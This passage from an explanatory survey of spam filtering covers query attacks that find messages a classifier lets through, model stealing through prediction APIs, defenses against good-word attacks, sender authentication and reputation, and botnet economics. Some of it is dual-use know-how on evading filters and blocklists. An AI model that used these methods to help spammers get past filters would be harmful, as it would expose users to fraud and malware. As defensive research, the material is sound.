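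If L is the number of rounds, this method and Lowd and Meek's both need on the order of L × n queries. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues reduced this to the order of L + √L × n by following one direction for several steps before testing the others. They also proved that every method needs at least n or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger. Their improvement matters mainly for very precise searches. With the constants from their proof, the upper limit for their method in the example is about 14,000 queries, which is more than the 10,000 for the first method. For a message within one part in a million of the MAC, the limit is about 22,000 instead of 44,000, but a spammer doesn't need such precision.

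When the accepted region is convex instead, the accepted message closest to the spammer's original may lie between the corners. Nelson and colleagues' method for this case uses queries to draw random samples from the accepted region, cuts away a part that can't contain a message close enough to the original, and repeats. It needs on the order of n⁵ queries, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 features that is 10¹⁵ queries, far more than any spammer could send, even though the theory counts the method as efficient.

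The number of test messages an attacker needs depends as much on the cost function, which measures changes to the message, as on the filter. If the cost function is straight-line distance and the blocked region is convex, getting within a factor of 2 of the smallest change that gets past the filter can take more than 10⁶² queries with 1,000 features. For edited email, however, adding up the separate changes is a more natural measure. In a later list of open problems in *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues noted that Lowd and Meek's factor of 2 for linear classifiers was still the only known result for yes-or-no features.

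### What a real spammer would run into

In these models the attacker can test any combination of features, but a spammer can only send emails. If a filter has one feature for the word "mortgage" and another for the string "gage", no email can contain the first without the second. The spammer may also not know which features the filter uses. This matters little for words, since short lists of guesses worked well in Lowd and Meek's experiment, but the runs that failed to start suggest that headers and other features are a bigger problem.

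The proofs also assume that a filter always gives the same message the same verdict. If the filter considers the sending address as well, its verdicts may vary for reasons unrelated to the words being tested. Random variation makes each verdict less informative, but Nelson and colleagues did not know whether it provably increases the number of queries needed.

Finally, the filter must stay the same during the search. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of today's filter would still be useful tomorrow. If an operator retrains every day, a spammer would have to send about three queries a second to finish a median search of 261,000 queries before the filter changes. But Nelson and colleagues pointed out that retraining on the queries themselves is risky because they can poison the filter.

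### The same attack on prediction services

Some of these obstacles disappear when companies sell access to their classifiers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied services that let customers submit feature values directly and returned a prediction. Most of the services also returned a confidence value, which makes a linear model very easy to copy. If the invented filter revealed how far each score was from the threshold, an empty message would give −3 and a message containing only "click" would give −1.5, so the weight of "click" must be the difference, 1.5. Copying a linear model with n features this way takes n + 1 queries.

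Hiding the confidence values leaves the attacker in the situation that Lowd and Meek studied. Tramèr and colleagues tested what they called the Lowd-Meek attack on logistic regression models and needed about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as with confidence values. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, those queries would cost about 21 cents. The number was low partly because the models had far fewer features than a spam filter.

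The Lowd-Meek attack works only on classifiers with two classes, and it fails if the service converts the customer's data into features itself, because the attacker can't run line searches on features directly. Tramèr and colleagues also tried training a copy of the classifier on its answers, choosing each new batch of queries from inputs the copy was least certain about. The copy matched the original on more than 99 percent of inputs after an average of 827 queries, and the method worked about as well when the service converted the data.

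### Limiting test messages

Nelson and colleagues describe the number of queries as a second burden on the attacker, since more queries need more resources and attract more suspicion. They argue that proving evasion takes more queries than an attacker can realistically send would be significant evidence that a filter is secure. An operator can reduce how many queries an attacker can realistically send by limiting how many messages each account or sender may test, but spammers can respond by opening more accounts or sending more slowly.

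If a provider would notice more than 100 test messages a day in one account, a spammer would need 2,610 accounts to finish a search of 261,000 queries in a day. The search with random words against the maximum entropy filter would need only 90. Spammers were creating thousands of Gmail accounts, so the limit would be no more than an inconvenience, even for the larger search.

Counting blocked messages may work better. In the basic version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, every accepted message in the main search shortens the list of changes by one. A search that begins with 300 changes therefore produces at most 300 accepted messages, and the filter blocks all the others. Hundreds of thousands of nearly identical blocked messages should be easy to notice, even if they go to many accounts.

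In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found the same weakness in more recent query attacks. Many of their queries would be flagged as malicious, and a security service may respond by slowing down or suspending the account. The redesigned attacks in the paper made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some needed many more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposed a way to adapt such attacks to the attacker's situation, however much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one.

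The spammers that researchers observed from the inside seem to have tested much less. In *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They found campaigns and email accounts used to check that new message templates got past filters. They also saw about 22,000 different templates in a few weeks, which they took as a sign that the spammers were constantly adjusting them.

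*Spamcraft*, the longer study by Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, weakens that interpretation. It found that in Storm's three most varied kinds of spam, a changing number in an identification string accounted for at least 94 percent of the different headers. The pharmacy spam used only ten different message bodies in 241 days. Of 188 campaigns, nine went to at most a tenth as many addresses as any of the others, and the researchers believed that these were brief tests of filters. Spammers could use such tests to learn whether a finished message got through, but a word-by-word search would have required many more versions of the text. But the researchers could see only what passed through Storm, so they would have missed any searches that its operators ran elsewhere.

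## Making the classifier harder to beat

The only remedy Lowd and Meek found for their good-word attacks was to retrain the filter often. Other researchers tried to build filters that could resist such attacks without retraining, and most of these defenses did well in their inventors' tests. Those results mean more if the simulated spammer knew about the defense and could respond to it.

### Retraining on the attack

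Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 Hotmail test messages in half. They padded the spam in one half, retrained the filters on that half, and tested them on the other. To pad a message, they added random words from lists of 1,000 good words found with the First-N and Best-N searches until it got through, and kept the original message if 100 words weren't enough. Since 5,000 new messages would have little influence among 500,000 old ones, they tried adding up to 100 copies of each and kept the number of copies that worked best.

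The table shows how much more or less spam each filter blocked than the original filter did when nobody was attacking.

| Filter and word list | Original filter, padded spam | Retrained filter, padded spam | Retrained filter, ordinary spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | −62.5% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | −87.2% | +1.4% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy, First-N | −99.8% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
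| Maximum entropy, Best-N | −99.9% | −0.15% | +0.9% |

Retraining reversed the effect of the attacks without making the filters worse at catching ordinary spam. The maximum entropy filter had been much easier to beat than naive Bayes but did about as well after retraining, so it depends more on being retrained often.

But the simulated spammer kept using the old word lists. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, got a similar result and stressed this limit. When they added ten good words to half of the training spam, a logistic regression filter caught about a third more of the spam in a test where half the messages had 500 good words added. When they added 30 or more words instead of ten, padding made a message easier to catch. But the padding in the training and test messages came from the same list, and a real spammer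 could use a different one.

Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed "(and hope!)" that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Suppose a search for a new list takes ten days, and the filter learns to recognize each list two days after the spammer starts using it. A spammer who is always searching has a working list for two days out of ten. If the search takes only one day, the spammer always has a working list. The operator's two days include the time needed to get labeled examples, and users often report spam late or not at all. Frequent retraining on strangers' mail also gives spammers more chances to poison the filter.

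### Spreading the weight over more words

A filter can also make each list less useful by not relying heavily on any one word. This table compares two invented filters, each with a threshold of 3. They give the same score to a spam that contains "mortgage" and nine other telltale words.

| | Relies on one word | Relies on ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "mortgage" | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each other word | 0.1 | 0.5 |
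| Score of the spam | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Score with "mortgage" disguised | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Words to disguise to get through | 1 | 4 |
| Score of a spam containing only "mortgage" | 4.1 | 0.5 |

As the last row shows, a filter with even weights will miss some undisguised spam if "mortgage" really is much better evidence than the other words.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a filter to expect missing words. For each training message, their method assumes that an opponent will delete the K features that do most to get the message classified correctly. It then chooses the weights that minimize

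½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢmᵢ + sᵢ)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, mᵢ is how far message i scores above the threshold, and yᵢ is 1 for spam and −1 for ham. The term sᵢ is the total contribution of the K deleted features, and C sets how much errors matter compared with large weights. Both filters in the table score the spam 2.0 above the threshold. If K is 1, the penalty for this message is 1 − 2.0 + 4.1 = 3.1 for the filter that relies on one word. For the other filter, 1 − 2.0 + 0.5 is negative, so the penalty is zero.

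The method also prepares the classifier for words being deleted from ham. Spammers cannot make these deletions, but preparing for them should spread weight over more ham words, so that adding any single good word would help a spammer less.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features and on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, training on only 50 messages each time. On the public collection, it beat an ordinary support vector machine even with no features deleted, perhaps because an ordinary filter trained on so few messages relies on accidental patterns. On the author's mail, it did better until about 20 features were deleted, after which neither filter did better than labeling every message ham.

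The test deleted features at random, which simulates an attacker who knows neither the filter nor the defense. The defender, however, chose K using messages with the same number of deletions as the test messages. A spammer who knew the weights would do more damage than random deletion, but the classifier is already trained against the worst choice of K features to delete. To go beyond the attacks covered in training, the spammer would have to delete more than K words or add good ones.

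The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. The number of variables grows with the number of messages times the number of features, and Globerson and Roweis thought it was feasible with about a thousand of each. The Hotmail filters, with 500,000 messages and 290,000 features, would have needed about 145 billion variables.

Later researchers gave the imagined attacker more freedom. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) found that assuming the most severe changes during training could be too pessimistic and make a filter do worse when the real attacks were mild. Others modeled filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other replies. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) pointed out that few methods suited yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present. Those few either assumed that the attacker would not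 reply optimally to the new filter or treated every loss for the filter as an equal gain for the attacker.

### Averaging many filters into one

Another way to even out the weights, which takes less computation, is to train many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and average their weights. Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed this method, among others, in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. A classifier trained without "mortgage" has to rely on weaker clues such as "rates", so those clues get more weight in the average. Training takes longer than it would for one classifier, but the result is a single linear classifier that runs as fast as any other.

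In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether averaging an ensemble, or group of classifiers, made the weights more even and the filter harder to beat. The attacker faces only one set of averaged weights, so a common argument for ensembles, that an attacker has to get past every classifier, doesn't apply here. They also doubted that argument in general, citing identity checks based on several body measurements, where faking one measurement was enough to get through.

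They tried random subsets of features, as Kolcz and Teo had, and bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the messages. The text filters trained on 20,000 messages from the TREC 2007 collection and classified the next 20,000. The simulated spammer could add or remove a limited number of words. In the hardest test, the spammer knew all the final weights and changed the words that mattered most.

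Bagging made the text filters somewhat more robust in that test. Random feature subsets helped logistic regression slightly, except in the smallest ensembles, but never helped the support vector machine. Nearly all the ensembles were also slightly more accurate on unmodified mail, so averaging had little downside besides longer training. With enough changes, however, every spam message still got past all the text filters.

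The spammer's knowledge made a bigger difference than averaging classifiers did. Before any attack, logistic regression caught nearly all the spam, averaged over thresholds that blocked up to 10 percent of legitimate mail. A spammer who knew the weights could bring this average down to 80 percent by changing fewer than 20 words, with or without an ensemble. A spammer with a partly wrong idea of which words mattered had to change more than 60, and one who chose words at random had to change more than 400.

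Biggio and colleagues also tested SpamAssassin, whose developers adjusted its weights by hand because they didn't trust the ones a learning algorithm produced. The hand-adjusted weights were much more even than any of the learned ones. They did worse on unmodified mail but were more robust than a single learned classifier against a spammer who knew the weights. The learned weights did better against random changes. Averaging weights learned on random subsets of the features made them as robust as the hand-adjusted ones against strong attacks, though it often reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

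Evenly distributed weights do not protect a filter against every attack. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that the best way to penalize large weights depends on the kind of evasion, and that penalizing false positives and false negatives differently during training can also make a filter more secure.

### Judging a message in parts

A filter can also score the parts of a message separately, so that good words in one part don't cancel telltale words in another. With the invented filter from earlier, adding "meeting" to the loan offer gets it through. If the filter scored that word separately, the offer would still score 4.5, above the threshold of 3, and the filter could block the whole message.

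Jorgensen and colleagues built such a filter with multiple-instance learning, a method first developed for predicting which drugs work. A molecule can take several shapes, and it is active if any one of them binds to its target. In the same way, their filter treats a message as spam if any part of it is spam. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the separate parts are spam, then

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

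If the two parts of a message have spam probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, the whole message has a spam probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.95, so the innocent part hardly changes the result. The training data has labels only for whole messages, so the filter has to learn word weights that make the formula fit those labels.

The researchers tried four ways of dividing a message. The simplest cuts it in half. The most successful, which they call split-term, sorts the message's words into three groups by whether they occurred mostly in spam, mostly in ham, or about equally in both. The other two compare the message with average spam and average ham.

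They tested these filters on 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection, in order of arrival, and added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They set each threshold so that 10 percent of blocked messages were legitimate, which is far more than most users would accept. The table shows the share of all spam caught and the area above the ROC curve (a lower area is better).

| Filter | Spam caught, no padding | Spam caught, 500 words | Area, no padding | Area, 500 words |
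|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 3.4% | 23.8% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 1.9% | 29.8% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 33.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 2.4% | 38.9% |

Naive Bayes lost about as much as if it had missed every padded message. Split-term lost very little, even though it had not been trained on padded spam. But it did worse than logistic regression on ordinary mail, where its area was almost three times as large. Any filter of this kind has trouble with a legitimate message that contains one suspicious part. When someone forwards a spam to a friend with an innocent comment, for example, the comment may no longer keep the message from being classified as spam.

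Ignoring all the innocent words that spammers can add would be simpler, but much of a filter's accuracy comes from those words. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the ham-like and neutral groups, padding had no effect, yet the filter never caught more than 75.7 percent of the spam.

In a harsher test, the spammer knew the training mail and the 500 features the filter used, and added every good word among those features to every spam message. Ordinary filters caught less than 6 percent of the spam. Split-term still caught about 74 percent, but 23 percent of the messages it blocked were legitimate. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

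Even this spammer did not adapt to the splitting. Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a tactic aimed at one of the splitting methods, which cuts each message in half. The spammer scattered good words through the offer instead of putting them all at the end, so both halves contained plenty. The share of spam caught fell from 67.3 to 50.6 percent. This tactic doesn't work on split-term, which ignores the position of words. A spammer who knew about split-term would probably disguise or replace the telltale words instead of adding innocent ones, and the researchers did nothing to counter disguised words.

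They also attacked Bratko and Filipič's compression filter, which won at TREC in 2005. When they added 500 good words to half of the spam, the filter caught as little as 63 percent of the original messages. By default the filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. This cut off padding at the end and had hidden part of the weakness.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement among the classifiers in an ensemble can also help an operator decide when to retrain. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, studied fake blogs that spammers built to raise the search ranking of other sites. They trained five classifiers, each on different evidence: the text, short strings of characters, outgoing links, the wording of links and the HTML tags. If spammers change only the text, the text classifier should start to disagree with the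 others.

After every 100 blogs, the program checked how often each pair of classifiers agreed. If any pair's agreement fell below 95 percent of its original level, the program retrained the classifier that appeared in the most such pairs. It used the majority vote as labels, so nobody had to label new examples by hand.

The five classifiers were trained on 1,400 blogs collected in 2005 and then tested on 1,500 from 2006. Without retraining, the ensemble's final accuracy was 93 percent. Retraining all five after every batch raised it to 95.1 percent and required 65 retrainings. Retraining only the weakest classifier when agreement fell raised it to 94.9 percent and required about seven.

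Nobody in this test was trying to beat the alarm. The two sets of blogs also came from different kinds of source, so part of the change was not caused by spammers. Chinavle and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers can agree and all be wrong. A spammer who knew about the alarm could try to cause this by changing the text, links and tags together. The ensemble would then label the new spam as legitimate and train on its own mistakes, much as Graham-Cumming's filter did when he flooded it with one-word messages.

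### Random answers

An operator could make some of the filter's verdicts random to disrupt searches for good words. But Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer who knows about this can repeat each query and average the results.

If a filter deliberately gives the wrong verdict 10 percent of the time, a spammer who sends each test message five times and accepts the majority verdict will be wrong only 0.9 percent of the time. The First-N search against the maximum entropy filter would grow from 4,262 queries to about 21,000, and about 37 of its conclusions would be wrong. The filter would also block one in ten of the legitimate messages it would otherwise have delivered.

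Making errors only near the threshold would harm fewer users. But it would also reveal which messages are close to the threshold, which spammers want to find out, because only those messages would sometimes get through and sometimes be blocked. Lowd and Meek argued this without running an experiment.

An operator can also build the randomness into a group of classifiers. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) studied whether this could keep an attacker from learning enough to get past the filter. They used the model of Dalvi and colleagues, and later wrote that they could not reach clear conclusions because the model's assumptions were unrealistic.

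### Tests on recent classifiers

Retraining on attacked messages is now usually called adversarial training, and researchers disagree about how far its benefits extend. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) calls it essential for phishing detectors and cites evidence that it also helps against kinds of attack not used in training. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of filters for text messages, objects that researchers typically test a classifier against the same attack it was trained on. Lowd and Meek's experiment had this weakness too. The 2026 study suggests combining adversarial training with an ensemble of classifiers, so that one altered message is less likely to fool them all.

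*Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a spam classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, using mild changes to the text and a simple clean-up step that converts altered text back to a standard form. It concludes that operators have to measure robustness directly, because accuracy on unmodified messages does not show it. The changes were chosen in advance, so the test did not cover a spammer who knew about the clean-up step and looked for changes it would miss.

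## Judging the sender instead of the message

The hypothetical filter gave the loan offer and the letter from the recipient's bank the same score, so it could not distinguish them. Knowing which message came from the bank would be enough to tell them apart.

One explanation for why email stayed usable is that providers learned to judge senders, which kept more spam out of inboxes than any text classifier did. A spammer can reword a message for almost nothing, but sending it from somewhere else takes another machine, account or domain. *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (Ramachandran and Feamster, 2006) made a similar argument. Spammers were still sending plenty of email. *Spamscatter* (Anderson, Fleizach and colleagues) cited industry estimates that spam made up over 80 percent of email in 2006, or as many as 85 billion messages a day.

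### Checking the address against a blocklist

Suppose the loan offer comes from a hijacked home computer with the IP address 203.0.113.7, and the spammer has put the bank's email address in the From field. The receiving server reverses the four numbers in the IP address, adds the domain name of a blocklist, and looks up the result in the DNS. If it finds a listing, it can refuse the message.

Early blocklists depended on complaints, but later ones got many of their entries from honeypots. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reported that one of these, the Composite Blocking List, held 4 to 6 million IP addresses at any time.

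To test such lists, Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain with no legitimate addresses and collected about 10 million spam messages between August 2004 and January 2006. As each message arrived, they checked its sending address against eight blocklists. About 80 percent of the spam came from an address on at least one list, but even the most aggressive list covered only about half. Because the domain received only spam, the test could not measure how much legitimate mail the lists would have blocked.

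A few spammers got around the lists by briefly announcing internet routes to blocks of addresses they had hijacked, sending their spam, and then withdrawing the routes. About half of the addresses they used were on none of the eight lists.

Two networks, in Korea and China, sent about 11 percent of the spam, and the top twenty sent more than a third. Individual addresses were much less useful as evidence, since about 85 percent of them sent this domain fewer than ten messages. Ramachandran and Feamster therefore suggested that filters treat mail from the networks that sent the most spam with more suspicion. They also compared their spam with some 700,000 legitimate messages received by a large email provider. Mostly different networks sent the most legitimate mail, but both kinds of mail came from much the same broad ranges of addresses, so an operator who blocked a whole range would usually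 lose legitimate mail too.

### Tying a message to a domain

An IP address identifies a machine, and a bank may replace its machines or share them with other companies. Its domain name lasts longer, but anyone can write that name in a From field. Operators now use three checks to detect this kind of forgery:

- With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiving server takes the domain from the return address on the envelope and checks whether the connecting machine is on that domain's list.
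- With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the body and some of the headers. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the DNS and verifies the signature.
- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the receiving server checks whether SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches the one in the From field. The domain's owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

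DMARC closes a gap in SPF and DKIM. A spammer can put his own domain on the envelope and a bank's domain in the From field. SPF then passes because it checks only the envelope, while the recipient sees only the bank's name. DMARC requires either SPF or DKIM to pass for a domain that matches the one in the From field. It doesn't require both because each can fail on legitimate mail. Forwarding often breaks SPF, since the forwarding machine is not on the sender's list of authorized servers, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature.

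This table shows the results for the bank's letter and for three ways of sending the loan offer.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | Whose record applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's letter | Pass | Pass | Pass | The bank's |
| Loan offer from a hijacked computer, forging the bank's domain | Fail | No signature | Fail | Nobody's |
| Loan offer from a domain the spammer has just bought | Pass | Pass | Pass | The new domain's, which is empty |
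| Loan offer from a hijacked webmail account | Pass | Pass | Pass | The webmail provider's |

The checks separate the bank's letter from the forgery, which the words could not do. But two of the three loan offers pass everything.

### A record for each domain

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) described how Gmail used authenticated domains to judge mail. Gmail could authenticate about 74 percent of nonspam and 40 percent of spam, according to *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of the paper. For domains that had not published SPF records, Gmail guessed which machines were likely to be theirs.

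These shares show how little a passed check means by itself. If 800 of every 1,000 messages are spam, 320 of the spams and 148 of the 200 legitimate messages will pass, so about 68 percent of the authenticated mail is spam. (The 80 percent is the industry estimate for all email, and Gmail's own share may have differed.)

Authentication lets the receiver identify a message's sender, and a separate service can then look up how that sender has behaved. Reports that spammers were adopting SPF and DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM, led some people to conclude that authentication had failed. eWeek replied that these spammers were helping their opponents.

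Gmail's reputation score was the percentage of a sender's mail that was not spam, based on the filter's earlier classifications and on users' reports. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a bank has sent 10,000 messages, and the filter delivered 9,900 of them. Users reported 20 of those as spam and rescued 60 other messages from the spam folder, so 9,940 count as good and the bank's reputation is 99.4. A spammer's new domain has also sent 10,000 messages. The filter delivered 600 and users reported 200 of those, so 400 count as good and the domain's reputation is 4.

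In Metro's account, Gmail treated mail from a domain with a score below about 5 as spam and mail from a domain with a score above about 80 as legitimate. A statistical filter handled everything in between. The loan offer from the spammer's domain would go to the spam folder however the spammer reworded it, and the bank could write about mortgages without its mail being marked as spam. Users' own choices about a sender overrode the general score.

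Most domains fell near one end of the scale or the other. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, Buchheit (2007) quoted Taylor's finding that spam domains clustered around zero, while other domains were spread more loosely between 90 and 100. The auction site eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to let its mail through. Many of the messages in the middle of the scale came from legitimate bulk senders with poor mailing practices.

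Google did not publish these scores. Justin Mason, the SpamAssassin developer, commented on Buchheit's post that the old DNS blocklists were still the only reputation data open to everyone. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed a system that would let organizations pool their records of authenticated senders. By 2009, most large providers used some kind of reputation technology, according to *MAAWG Explains Messaging Reputation Assessment* (2009), an industry group's press release on Dark Reading.

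### New machines, borrowed accounts and fresh domains

Spammers' responses to authentication were predictable. *Meng’s White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, written by Wong, the head of the SPF Council, and online by 2005, included a section advising spammers to publish SPF records, buy their own domains, reuse expired ones and try to fool the reputation services.

A new domain has no bad record. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, found that spammers could buy domains in bulk for under $1 each. The study covered domains that spam linked to, but domains used to send mail cost the same. Mail providers can respond by distrusting new senders. Word to the Wise, a consultancy for companies that send bulk mail, describes providers that limit how fast a sender can deliver mail while they work out whether it is a spammer. These limits also slow down honest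 companies with new mail servers.

Spammers used botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control, to get around blocklists. Ramachandran and Feamster had a list of computers infected with a program called Bobax, and about three-quarters of those that spammed their domain did so during a single period of less than two minutes. The operator of a small mail server therefore has little chance to learn about a machine from that server's mail, but a shared list can combine evidence from many servers.

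Kanich and colleagues measured how quickly a shared blocklist added computers in the Storm botnet. Of 40,864 Storm computers that sent back delivery reports, 81 percent appeared on the Composite Blocking List. About three-quarters of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any spam to send. Half of the remaining listed computers were added within an hour and a half. Most receiving domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's spam after the computer was listed. Kanich and colleagues pointed out that filters could also have learned to recognize the campaign's text by then, so the blocklist may not explain the whole drop.

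Hijacked and fraudulent accounts are harder to deal with because their mail comes from services with good reputations. Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers had begun sending from reputable free email services to get around SPF and DKIM. To open thousands of accounts, the spammers had people solve the picture puzzles meant to keep out programs. Some were paid, and others thought they were unlocking a website. Blocking the whole service would cut off its honest users, so the service has to filter its outgoing mail, often without finding out whether the recipients considered it spam. Simpson, writing for the email company MailChannels, called this the Achilles heel of authentication and reputation systems. A hijacked server becomes more useful to spammers as receivers put more trust in known senders.

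### Botnets, buyers and banks

Attacks on the business behind spam may also have helped contain it, along with filters. In November 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose customers ran the control servers of several large botnets. Filtering companies estimated that worldwide spam fell by half or more within days. It climbed back over the following months as the botnet operators found new hosts and rebuilt their networks.

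The drop was too sudden for a change in filters to explain, so it is strong evidence that much of the world's spam depended on a few servers. It is weaker evidence that less spam reached inboxes, because people with good filters would hardly have noticed the drop if most of the missing spam came from addresses already on blocklists.

Kanich and colleagues measured what spam earned that spring. They ran eight computers in the Storm botnet that relayed instructions to the machines sending the spam, and changed the links in those instructions to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Visitors to their copy of an online pharmacy could fill a shopping cart but got an error message at checkout. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

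| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Per million messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent over 26 days | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages accepted by the receiving server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 238,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.08 |

Graham's best case had been fifteen responses per million. In this study, visits were twice that common, but sales were almost 200 times rarer. The 28 shopping carts totaled $2,731.88. The researchers' computers handled about 1.5 percent of Storm, so the whole botnet may have sold about $7,000 worth of pills a day.

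At the going rate of about $80 per million messages, this mailing would have cost about $27,800, or nearly $1,000 for each sale of about $100. Graham had predicted that filters would make spam unprofitable, and apparently they had for anyone paying that rate. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the people selling the pills owned the botnet and so paid far less. They warned against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns. The sales count also can't separate the effect of filters from that of dead addresses and uninterested readers.

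A botnet can also use spam to grow. The researchers replaced Storm's malware with a harmless program, and 541 people ran it after receiving about 120 million messages that posed as electronic postcards or April Fools' jokes. The rate of infection per message would have been more than 50 times the pharmacy's rate of sales. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers to Storm a day, each with an address that might not be on a blocklist yet.

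The websites that took customers' orders were fewer and more stable than the machines that sent the mail. Anderson and colleagues followed the links in a week's worth of spam, over a million messages, and found more than 2,000 separate scams. Only 6 percent used more than one server. One software seller's spam came from 85 machines in 30 countries, but its links led to three servers.

Levchenko and colleagues traced the spam business through to payment. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, identified shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, and placed more than 100 orders. In one case, a botnet advertised a pharmacy whose domain was nine days old. The domain's name server was in China, the website in Brazil, the payment page in Turkey and the bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from India.

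Levchenko and colleagues identified the bank that handled the payment for 76 orders. Assuming that all the shops in a sales program used the same bank, three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a domain or a server cheaply and quickly, but opening a new merchant account takes days or weeks. The researchers therefore considered banks the weakest point in the business. Four months later, many of the programs still used the same banks, though many others had switched.

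Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The 95% figure also covers only three kinds of goods. Phishing and stock promotions don't need a merchant account.

### The rules for bulk senders since 2024

Authentication was optional for most senders until the largest providers made it a condition of delivery. Google and Yahoo began requiring it of bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft did the same for its consumer mail services in May 2025. Spamhaus (2025), which publishes blocklists, described the policy as "no auth, no entry" and expected it to apply to small senders eventually.

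According to documentation from Twilio, which runs a bulk-mail service, Google requires every sender to authenticate their mail, and those who send more than 5,000 messages a day must also use DMARC. If the domain in the From field matches neither the SPF domain nor the DKIM domain, Gmail can reject the message and send back the reason. Saleshandy, another bulk-mail company, gives Gmail's limit for spam complaints as 0.3 percent, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages, and advises senders to stay below 0.1 percent.

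A spammer can meet the technical requirements as easily as a bank can. The loan offer from the new domain would still pass, but complaints about it would count against that domain. The rules therefore make it harder to send bulk mail without using a domain that can develop a reputation.

Senders can follow part of their record in Google's Postmaster Tools. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* lists dashboards for complaint rates, authentication and the reputation of a sender's addresses and domains. Saleshandy reports that a version launched in late 2025 replaced the reputation grades with a pass or a fail.

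The DMARC specification has also changed, and the new text is RFC 9989. *How much does subdomain reputation affect core domain reputation?* (2025), a guide by Suped, which sells email monitoring, was updated for it in September 2026. DMARC groups an organization's subdomains under one main domain when it checks for a match. The guide says that a subdomain usually earns its own reputation first but that its behavior also affects the parent domain. A company therefore can't count on protecting its main domain's reputation by sending its riskiest mailings from a subdomain.

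### Dividing the credit

Gmail's reputation system gives one reason not to credit sender evidence alone. A statistical filter decided the cases in the middle, and its verdicts also went into the reputation scores. In the invented example, the spammer's domain had a reputation of 4 because 9,600 of its 10,000 messages counted as spam. The filter had caught 9,400 of those, and users had reported the other 200. If the filter relied mainly on the text, most of the evidence about this sender came from the content of its messages.

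Text classifiers often use evidence about senders. The best filters at TREC caught nearly all the spam without access to blocklists, but they could read the headers, including the addresses of sending machines. *Spam filtration utilizing sender activity data* (Bocharov and Goodman, 2012), a patent application filed in 2006, described training a filter on counts of a sender's past activity, alone or in combination with other filters. Such a filter combines the two approaches by learning from labeled examples how to judge senders.

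Providers also kept improving their text classifiers after they adopted reputation systems. Google reported a large gain from RETVec in 2023, long after Gmail began to score domains. Google's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* says the filters weigh IP addresses, domains, authentication and user feedback together. Word to the Wise advises senders whose mail lands in the spam folder to look at the content and the domains it links to, since their IP address's reputation is probably not the cause.

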